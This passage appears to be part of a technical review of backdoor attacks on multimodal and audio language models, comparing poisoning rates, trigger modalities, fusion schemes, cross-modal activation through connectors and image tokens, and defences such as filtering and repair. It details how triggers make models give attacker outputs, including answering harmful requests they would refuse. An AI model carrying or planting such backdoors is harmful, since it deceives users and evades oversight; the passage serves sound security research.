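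| Picture trigger | Late: clean sound | Late: tone | Late: noise | Early: clean sound | Early: tone | Early: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.0 | 77.9 | – | 92.2 | 93.7 |
| Patch | 67.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Blended image | 75.1 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Wave pattern | 68.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Warped frames | 68.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
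| Frequency pattern | 67.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Frame lag | 63.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Compression glitches | 64.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Motion blur | 69.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The attack almost always works with both triggers, under either kind of fusion. With one trigger, it still works on more than 92% of clips under early fusion, but on only 63% to 78% under late fusion.

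The single-trigger entries appear to come from systems that pair one backdoored network with one clean network, not from a system trained on both triggers and tested with one. This difference should matter little under late fusion, because a backdoored network behaves almost like a clean one when its trigger is absent. A classifier trained on both triggers might rely on them differently under early fusion.

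### Why a clean network can block the attack

An example with made-up scores shows how late fusion weakens a single trigger. In it, a clip shows someone playing the guitar, the attacker's chosen answer is "bowling", and only the sound contains a trigger.

| | Guitar | Bowling |
|---|---|---|
| Sound network, triggered | 1 | 8 |
| Picture network, uncertain | 4 | 0 |
| **Total with the uncertain picture** | **5** | **8** |
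| Picture network, confident | 10 | 0 |
| **Total with the confident picture** | **11** | **8** |

The sound network scores bowling 7 points higher than guitar, so the attack succeeds unless the picture network scores guitar more than 7 points higher than bowling. If the picture also contains a trigger, both networks score bowling higher, which explains the success rates near 100%.

Whether the attack fails depends on the size of the clean network's lead, not on how often its answer is right. The clean sound network recognises only about half of the actions, yet picture triggers failed on 25% to 37% of clips when paired with it. Sound triggers failed on 22% to 29% when paired with the far more accurate picture network. A confident wrong answer from the clean network can block the attack just as a correct one can, because the system still doesn't give the attacker's answer.

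One modality can mislead a model's combined decision even without an attacker. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025) studies emotion recognition from text, sound and video, and describes cases in which a confident mistake in one modality has this effect.

Early fusion changes the result because the system learns how to combine the modalities. If the new classifier trains on poisoned clips, the strong visual evidence in the example causes an error, and training increases the weight on the trigger's feature until the error disappears. Doubling the trigger's contribution from 8 to 16 would be enough, since bowling would then score 16 against 11. Hammoud and colleagues' late fusion involves no training after the scores are combined, so the error remains. Hammoud and colleagues don't say whether the early-fusion classifier's training set contained the poisoned clips, but the attack's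 high success rates suggest it did.

If this explanation is right, the late-fusion result depends on training the networks separately. In the late-fusion models in the theory of fusion depth, the encoders are trained together, so the encoders could correct the same error, and their triggers would also compete.

The kind of fusion also changes which modality looks more vulnerable. The two sound triggers did better than the average picture trigger under late fusion, but worse than every picture trigger under early fusion.

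Hammoud and colleagues suggest late fusion as a defence for an owner who outsources the most expensive network and trains the others in-house. With only two networks, most attacks still succeed. Late fusion is also less accurate when there is no backdoor, recognising 80.3% of actions compared with 84.7% for early fusion.

### Which modality to poison in speech recognition

In *Backdooring Multimodal Learning* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024), Han, Wu and colleagues trained single models on triggers in both sound and video. Their main sound experiment used a system that transcribes speech from an audio recording and a video of the speaker's mouth. The system joins the encoded sound and video before processing them further, so it is closer to early fusion.

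The video trigger was a white square, 5 pixels wide, in the corner of the mouth region. The sound trigger was the spoken phrase "Hi, Siri" laid over the first second. An attack counted as successful if the word "consider" appeared in the transcript. The next table gives the success rates (%) when the poisoned examples were chosen at random from a training set of 45,839.

| Poisoned examples | Joint-only: sound alone | Joint-only: video alone | Joint-only: both | Mixed: sound alone | Mixed: video alone | Mixed: both |
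|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 (0.05%) | 0.0 | 73.5 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 80.1 | 91.5 |
| 46 (0.1%) | 0.3 | 65.9 | 93.2 | 36.7 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| 92 (0.2%) | 2.5 | 20.7 | 93.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 229 (0.5%) | 6.5 | 0.7 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 95.1 |

With 23 joint-only examples, the backdoor depends mostly on the video. With 229, neither trigger works alone but the pair succeeds on 95.8% of clips, so the model has nearly learned to require both triggers. If the clean rate is zero, CTI rises from about 18 to 89 points. The model learned this without the counterexamples that the question-answering and chat models needed.

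Han and colleagues instead attribute these numbers to one modality's information suppressing the other's, and they think this suppression grows with the poisoning rate. But if the video trigger were suppressing the sound trigger, the video trigger should still work by itself, and at the highest poisoning rate it almost never does.

A more plausible explanation is that the model split its reliance evenly between the two triggers, which can leave each one below the threshold alone, as in the one-layer illustration. When Han and colleagues trained models on a single trigger, the sound trigger succeeded much less often than the video trigger with 23 examples (57.9% compared with 88.2%), but about as often with 229 (94.2% and 95.8%). A model trained on both triggers may therefore have relied on the video when it had too few examples to learn the sound, and on both when it had enough. Measuring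 the model's score for "consider" with each trigger alone would test this. The drop in video-only success is unlikely to result from which examples happened to be poisoned, because it was just as steep, from 88.7% to 0.1%, when Han and colleagues selected the examples by their effect on the gradient.

With enough poisoned examples, mixed poisoning produced a backdoor that either trigger could activate, which it never did in Wang and colleagues' image editor. The mix of triggers in the poisoned set also mattered. One version of the attack also selected which triggers each example carried. At the 0.2% poisoning rate, the sound trigger alone succeeded on 92.4% of clips when this version selected from all the training data, but on 17.6% when it selected from a fifth of the data. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the second selection containing more examples with only the video trigger.

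### Whether video really dominates

Han and colleagues conclude that video dominates the backdoor in this task, even though sound matters more for ordinary transcription. The input a model ordinarily relies on most may not be the one in which it learns triggers best, as with robot-control models, but the evidence for video's advantage is narrow. It comes mainly from the models trained on 23 examples, and from comparing one sound trigger with one kind of square.

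The balance between the video and audio triggers depends on the size of the square. Han and colleagues trained each trigger alone, then divided its success rate by the sum of the two rates. The video trigger's share was 60% with a square 5 or 20 pixels wide, but 52% with a single pixel. A different phrase in the soundtrack might also shift the balance.

They also warn that poisoning both modalities can work less well than poisoning one, but the evidence for this in speech recognition is thin. At poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the two triggers together scored about 1.5 points below the better single trigger, a difference of about 16 clips in a test set of 1,082. At 0.05%, combining them seemed to help, scoring 91.2% compared with 88.2% for video alone. However, another table in the paper gives 88.2% for what appears to be the same combined setting, which would remove the gain.

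The paper's two other tasks combine text with pictures and use the same triggers, a blue square in the middle of the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the text. In visual question answering, the word dominated. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and each trigger trained alone, the word succeeded on over 99% of inputs in all five models, and the square on at most 0.5%.

The other task was to sort social media posts about natural disasters into informative and uninformative ones, and there the square did better.

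| Poisoning rate | Square (%) | Word (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90.2 | 80.3 | 86.2 |
| 1% | 95.3 | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| 2% | 97.6 | 86.4 | 91.6 |

The triggers were the same, so the reversal must come from differences in the models, the tasks or the data. The frozen object detector is an obvious possible cause, since the post classifier uses an ordinary image network instead.

Adding the word to the square lowered the success rate by four to seven points, a larger drop than in speech recognition. Han and colleagues don't report how often either trigger works alone on the model trained with both, so it's unclear whether that model's backdoor had come to depend on the word, the less reliable trigger. They also don't report how often a clean classifier labels an informative post uninformative, the baseline for all three columns.

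### Sound triggers in newer models

Audio language models, which answer spoken requests, can also learn sound triggers. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 5% of the training data for three of these models so that a trigger would make them answer harmful requests they should refuse. The triggers were changes to the recording itself.

| Sound trigger | Qwen2-Audio (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) | MiniCPM-o (%) |
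|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking speed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Emotional tone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Background noise | 82.0 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| Accent | 34.3 | 40.7 | 78.2 |
| Volume | 6.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

Lin and colleagues infer that the audio encoders are insensitive to volume. If so, volume triggers fail for the same reason as a plain patch that an object detector misses. Success rates range from about 5% to 100% depending on the trigger, so a result for "sound triggers" in general would mean little.

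How often a trigger must occur also depends on the attacker's goal. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) used a typewriter click lasting about a fifth of a second as a trigger. One click was enough to control a speech model's answers about the speaker, such as their emotion, but the click had to repeat throughout the recording to control the transcript.

In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a particular person's voice triggers the backdoor, which suppresses the transcript. Averaged over four target speakers, the attack worked on 86.8% of real recordings with Whisper-large, a speech recogniser. It worked on only 18% to 32% with the Qwen and Voxtral models, which connect speech to a language model. Other people's voices rarely triggered the backdoor.

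These experiments show that a model can learn a sound trigger, but not whether it would still learn one alongside a trigger word or an image patch. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained one model on a sound trigger together with a text or image trigger, then tested each alone. *BackdoorMBTI* (2024), a benchmark covering images, text and audio, uses a separate task for each. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues) attacks models that combine sound, video and language, but it alters the sound at test time and plants no backdoor.

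MiniCPM-o would suit such an experiment because it accepts images as well as speech and text. Researchers could pair a trigger word first with a change of speed, which works every time when used alone, and then with an accent, which works about three-quarters of the time. If the word dominated the accent but not the speed, the strength of the sound trigger would matter more than its modality. Adding an image trigger would require testing all eight combinations, since TMA and CTI alone can't identify the rule for three modalities.

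## Backdoors planted in one modality and activated through another

In two studies from 2026, researchers planted a backdoor in one modality and then constructed inputs in another modality that produced the attacker's output. Tests of multimodal backdoors normally use only the triggers that the attacker planted. If a model responds to the trigger word but ignores the image trigger, other images might still activate the backdoor.

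### One space for several kinds of input

The connector gives pictures and sound the same format as words, which are lists of numbers, or vectors. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the computation as

y = L(C(E(x)), q)

Here x is the picture or recording, E its encoder, C the connector, L the language model, q the user's instruction and y the answer. The answer depends on x only through C(E(x)). If L outputs the attacker's sentence when a poisoned photograph is mapped to a certain point, it will also output that sentence for a recording mapped to the same point.

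Ordinary recordings are unlikely to land near a trigger from another modality by accident, because encoders that match pictures with sounds and captions still keep each modality in a somewhat separate part of the embedding space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. An attacker who knows the model's weights can alter an input so that it crosses the gap, even if the model has no backdoor. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) reports altering pictures and sounds so that the ImageBind encoder placed them close to a chosen input from another modality.

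### A poisoned connector

Wang, Bai and colleagues poisoned the connector and left the encoder and language model unchanged. They mixed 450 clean examples with 50 poisoned ones, which were a single photograph, recording or caption and 49 variants of it. The attacker's target output was "This is a backdoor". To activate the backdoor, they altered new inputs to move their vectors close to those of the poisoned examples, and paired these inputs with the instruction used during poisoning.

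They tested three chat models. PandaGPT and NExT-GPT can pass text through the same connector as pictures and sound, separately from the user's instruction. ChatBridge sends text straight to the language model, so it has no text results. The table gives the highest success rate for each direction within the permitted amount of alteration.

| Model | Poisoned modality | Altered image (%) | Altered sound (%) | Altered text (%) |
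|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| PandaGPT | Sound | 74.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| NExT-GPT | Sound | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ChatBridge | Image | 100.0 | 61.0 | – |
| ChatBridge | Sound | 89.0 | 100.0 | – |

In PandaGPT, the hardest direction was from poisoned sound to altered images, while in ChatBridge the reverse was harder. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute the PandaGPT result to distance, because unaltered images started farthest from the region of the poisoned sound. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because unaltered images started closer to the poisoned text than other captions did, yet altered images activated the backdoor less often than altered captions.

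The activation rates fall steeply when the attacker is allowed to change the input less. When the limit on changes to each pixel was cut to a quarter, images activated PandaGPT's sound backdoor 1.5% of the time and its text backdoor 14.5% of the time. Even a backdoor planted in sound activated on only 0.5% of inputs when the limit on changes to a recording was cut to a tenth.

Only the image results come from inputs that someone could upload as an ordinary file. For sound, Wang, Bai and colleagues altered the features the encoder receives, and for text they altered the ImageBind embedding without finding words that would produce the altered version. They describe the text test as a diagnostic. The high rates in the last column therefore don't show that any real sentence can activate the backdoor.

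### The same target on a clean connector

Wang, Bai and colleagues found that unaltered inputs never produced the attacker's sentence, but they checked this only in the modality they had poisoned. In a more informative control, they searched directly for inputs that would make PandaGPT produce the sentence when its connector was clean. The next table compares that control with the six cross-modal directions.

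| Poisoned → altered | Poisoned connector (%) | Clean connector (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image → sound | 99.2 | 98.5 | +0.7 |
| Image → text | 99.4 | 99.2 | +0.2 |
| Sound → image | 74.5 | 81.5 | −7.0 |
| Sound → text | 98.5 | 99.2 | −0.7 |
| Text → image | 92.5 | 81.5 | +11.0 |
| Text → sound | 95.0 | 98.5 | −3.5 |
| Average | 93.2 | 93.1 | +0.1 |

Wang, Bai and colleagues make this comparison only for the image-poisoned connector, which outperforms the clean one in every modality. But the clean connector was not poisoned in any modality, so its results are an equally good baseline for the other directions. Averaged across all six directions, the backdoor gave no advantage.

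This follows from the formula, because the language model is the same in both cases. A vector that makes it output "This is a backdoor" will do so whichever connector delivers it. Poisoning maps the chosen photograph and its variants into a region that must already have led to that sentence, and so shows the attacker which region to target.

Knowing the destination helps the attacker somewhat, because they can construct inputs without running the language model. Wang, Bai and colleagues also stress that the attacker needs no feedback from the deployed system. That advantage is smaller if the clean connector is public, because the attacker could then run the direct search on a local copy.

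The paper doesn't report what happens when the inputs constructed for the poisoned connector go through the clean one. If those inputs still produced the sentence, the poisoning would have helped the attacker find them but wouldn't be needed for activation.

### A trigger word among the image tokens

*Under the Skin* tests whether backdoors planted through text can be activated through images. It fine-tunes 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families on text alone, using 200 clean prompts and the same prompts with a trigger. Combining four triggers with four target behaviours gives 16 backdoored versions of each model.

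Most of the tests left the prompt clean and replaced some of the image tokens, usually 10%, with the trigger's own vectors instead of constructing a picture. This shows whether the language model responds to a trigger placed among the image tokens, but not whether any picture could produce those vectors.

InternVL-3 allows a comparison by model size. The table gives averages over the four triggers with a plain black image. The attacker's output was either a refusal or an insult.

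| Size | Output | No trigger (%) | Trigger among image tokens (%) | Trigger in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Refusal | 10.1 | 37.4 | 95.1 |
| 2B | Refusal | 21.1 | 84.5 | 99.8 |
| 8B | Refusal | 9.6 | 39.9 | 99.3 |
| 14B | Refusal | 18.3 | 68.1 | 100.0 |
| 1B | Insult | 23.8 | 36.5 | 78.5 |
| 2B | Insult | 54.9 | 90.3 | 94.9 |
| 8B | Insult | 30.8 | 45.6 | 76.3 |
| 14B | Insult | 7.1 | 23.8 | 87.8 |

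Moving the trigger to the image tokens raised the refusal rate at every model size, but the gain did not increase steadily with size. It was 27 points for the smallest model, 63 for the 2B model, 30 for the 8B model and 50 for the largest.

### High rates without a trigger

The untriggered rates in that table are high for a backdoor that should be inactive without its trigger. Adding a black image seems to be enough to make some of the models refuse more often. The 2B model refused 2.4% of clean prompts with no image and 21.1% with the black image.

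The problem was worse with real photographs. The researchers asked the models to describe photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday images, and tested eight backdoors per model. In the 14B InternVL model, six of the eight produced the attacker's output for every photograph without the trigger. The other two never produced it, with or without the trigger's vectors inserted. Inserting the vectors therefore had no measurable effect on this model, the largest tested.

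Across all 13 models, photographs without a trigger produced the attacker's output at least half the time for 28 of the 102 backdoors with a reported rate. This is probably because the fine-tuning data contained no pictures, so the models weren't trained to keep describing them normally. *Under the Skin* excludes 26 of the 208 backdoored models from its summary, including those that were always triggered, but the detailed results still list some that gave the attacker's output every time.

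In the sentiment task, an untriggered rate near 50% is normal because "negative", the attacker's answer, is correct for about half of the clean reviews.

The best evidence that a backdoor trained only on text can be activated through the part of the input reserved for images comes from LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and the 4B Gemma-3 model. Neither model gave the attacker's output on untriggered photographs, but both gave the refusal or the insult every time when the inserted vectors came from the made-up word "BadMagic". In Gemma, replacing a single image token produced the refusal 99% of the time and the insult every time.

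Other triggers transferred less well. "Discussing 2024" worked as text but had no effect in either model when it replaced 10% of the image tokens. During training it was always at the start of the prompt, whereas "BadMagic" appeared at random positions. This counts against the paper's hypothesis that a trigger's position hardly matters, though "Discussing 2024" succeeded on 89.5% of photographs in the 2B InternVL model.

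The paper also claims that changing modality can raise the success rate by up to 330%. The figure appears to come from a Gemma backdoor that worked on 18.5% of photographs with the trigger in the prompt and on 80% with ten inserted vectors. The size of the increase depends on that low starting rate, and the result was erratic, since five inserted vectors gave a rate of only 27%.

No clean model went through the same tests. Inserting the vectors of an ordinary word into the backdoored models would be another useful control. Since a black image alone can raise the refusal rate, some of the effect might come from unfamiliar image tokens in general, at least in the models with high untriggered rates.

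### From inserted vectors to real pictures

The researchers also tried to make altered photographs for eight of the backdoors, using 100 photographs for each and a limited number of attempts. One method used the known trigger as a guide, and the other searched only for the attacker's output. The table compares the results with those for inserted vectors.

| Model | Output, trigger | Untriggered photo (%) | Vectors inserted (%) | Altered photo, trigger as guide (%) | Altered photo, no guide (%) |
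|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | Insult, "BadMagic" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0 | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| InternVL-3 1B | Insult, "BadMagic" | 0 | 68.5 | 48 | 71 |
| InternVL-3 2B | Refusal, "Discussing 2024" | 0 | 89.5 | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3 8B | Refusal, three words | 0 | 65 | 4 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Mistral 7B | Insult, "BadMagic" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna 7B | Insult, "BadMagic" | 0 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
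| LLaVA-Vicuna 13B | Refusal, "OpenAI" | 16 | 83 | 100 | 100 |

Success with inserted vectors is a poor predictor of whether a picture can activate a backdoor. In LLaVA-Mistral, inserted vectors activated the backdoor every time, but neither method found an altered photograph that did. The paper's proof that a trigger can always change modality assumes that the image pathway is invertible, so that some picture produces exactly the trigger's vectors. Real encoders are not guaranteed to have this property, and it is unclear whether more attempts would have found a photograph that worked.

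In the 2B InternVL model, no untriggered photograph activated the backdoor, but 83% of photographs did after alteration. Using the trigger to guide the alteration helped in this model, since the other method succeeded on only 24%. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because each InternVL model had a different backdoor and the 14B model wasn't included.

### Dominance describes the planted triggers

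The backdoors in *Under the Skin* were designed to follow the text-only rule. The training pictures had no trigger and contributed nothing to the backdoor, yet a constructed picture activated it in some models. Testing with the planted triggers would miss this because none of the four runs used for TMA and CTI includes a constructed picture.

Text dominance has therefore been shown only for particular triggers. Wang, Dai and colleagues' stop-sign result, for example, doesn't extend to every picture. Neither 2026 study of constructed inputs used a model with triggers planted in both modalities, so they don't show whether a failed image trigger makes such pictures easier to construct.

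Blocking the trigger word may not stop an attacker who has the model's weights. But finding an image that produces the attacker's output doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, since the direct search succeeded on 81.5% of images with PandaGPT's clean connector. A better test would compare how much an image must be altered to produce that output in the suspect model and in a clean one. With the smallest permitted change, images activated PandaGPT's image backdoor 92.5% of the time, but Wang, Bai and colleagues give no clean result at that level.

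### Repairing the model and filtering its inputs

Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to repair the image-poisoned connector in PandaGPT by training it further on clean images and captions. After 20 passes through the data, attacks with altered images succeeded 81.0% of the time, down from 99.5%, but attacks with altered sound or text still succeeded more than 99% of the time. A defender who tested only the poisoned modality would overestimate the repair. The sound and text figures are hard to interpret, though, because the direct search did almost as well on a connector that had never had a backdoor.

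Removing up to 30% of the connector had little effect. At 40%, the attack's success rate fell to 4% for images, 15% for sound and 25% for text, while a caption-quality score fell from 0.185 to 0.165.

Filtering the image worked better when the attacker had not planned for it. JPEG compression at every quality tested and moderate blurring each reduced the attack's success rate to zero, with a small loss in caption quality. When the attacker planned for the filter, the success rate recovered to between 82.5% and 93% with compression and to at least 97% with blurring. The tests did not include filters for sound.

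*Under the Skin* proposes a change of architecture instead. Most of the models it tests put image and text tokens in one sequence, but Llama 3.2 Vision keeps them separate and connects them through cross-attention. Inserting the trigger's vectors on the image side activated none of that model's eight backdoors, even when they replaced 90% of the image representation. However, the text trigger reliably activated only three of the eight. The test may also be easier to pass in this design, because word vectors don't normally enter through the image side. An altered photograph would be a fairer test.
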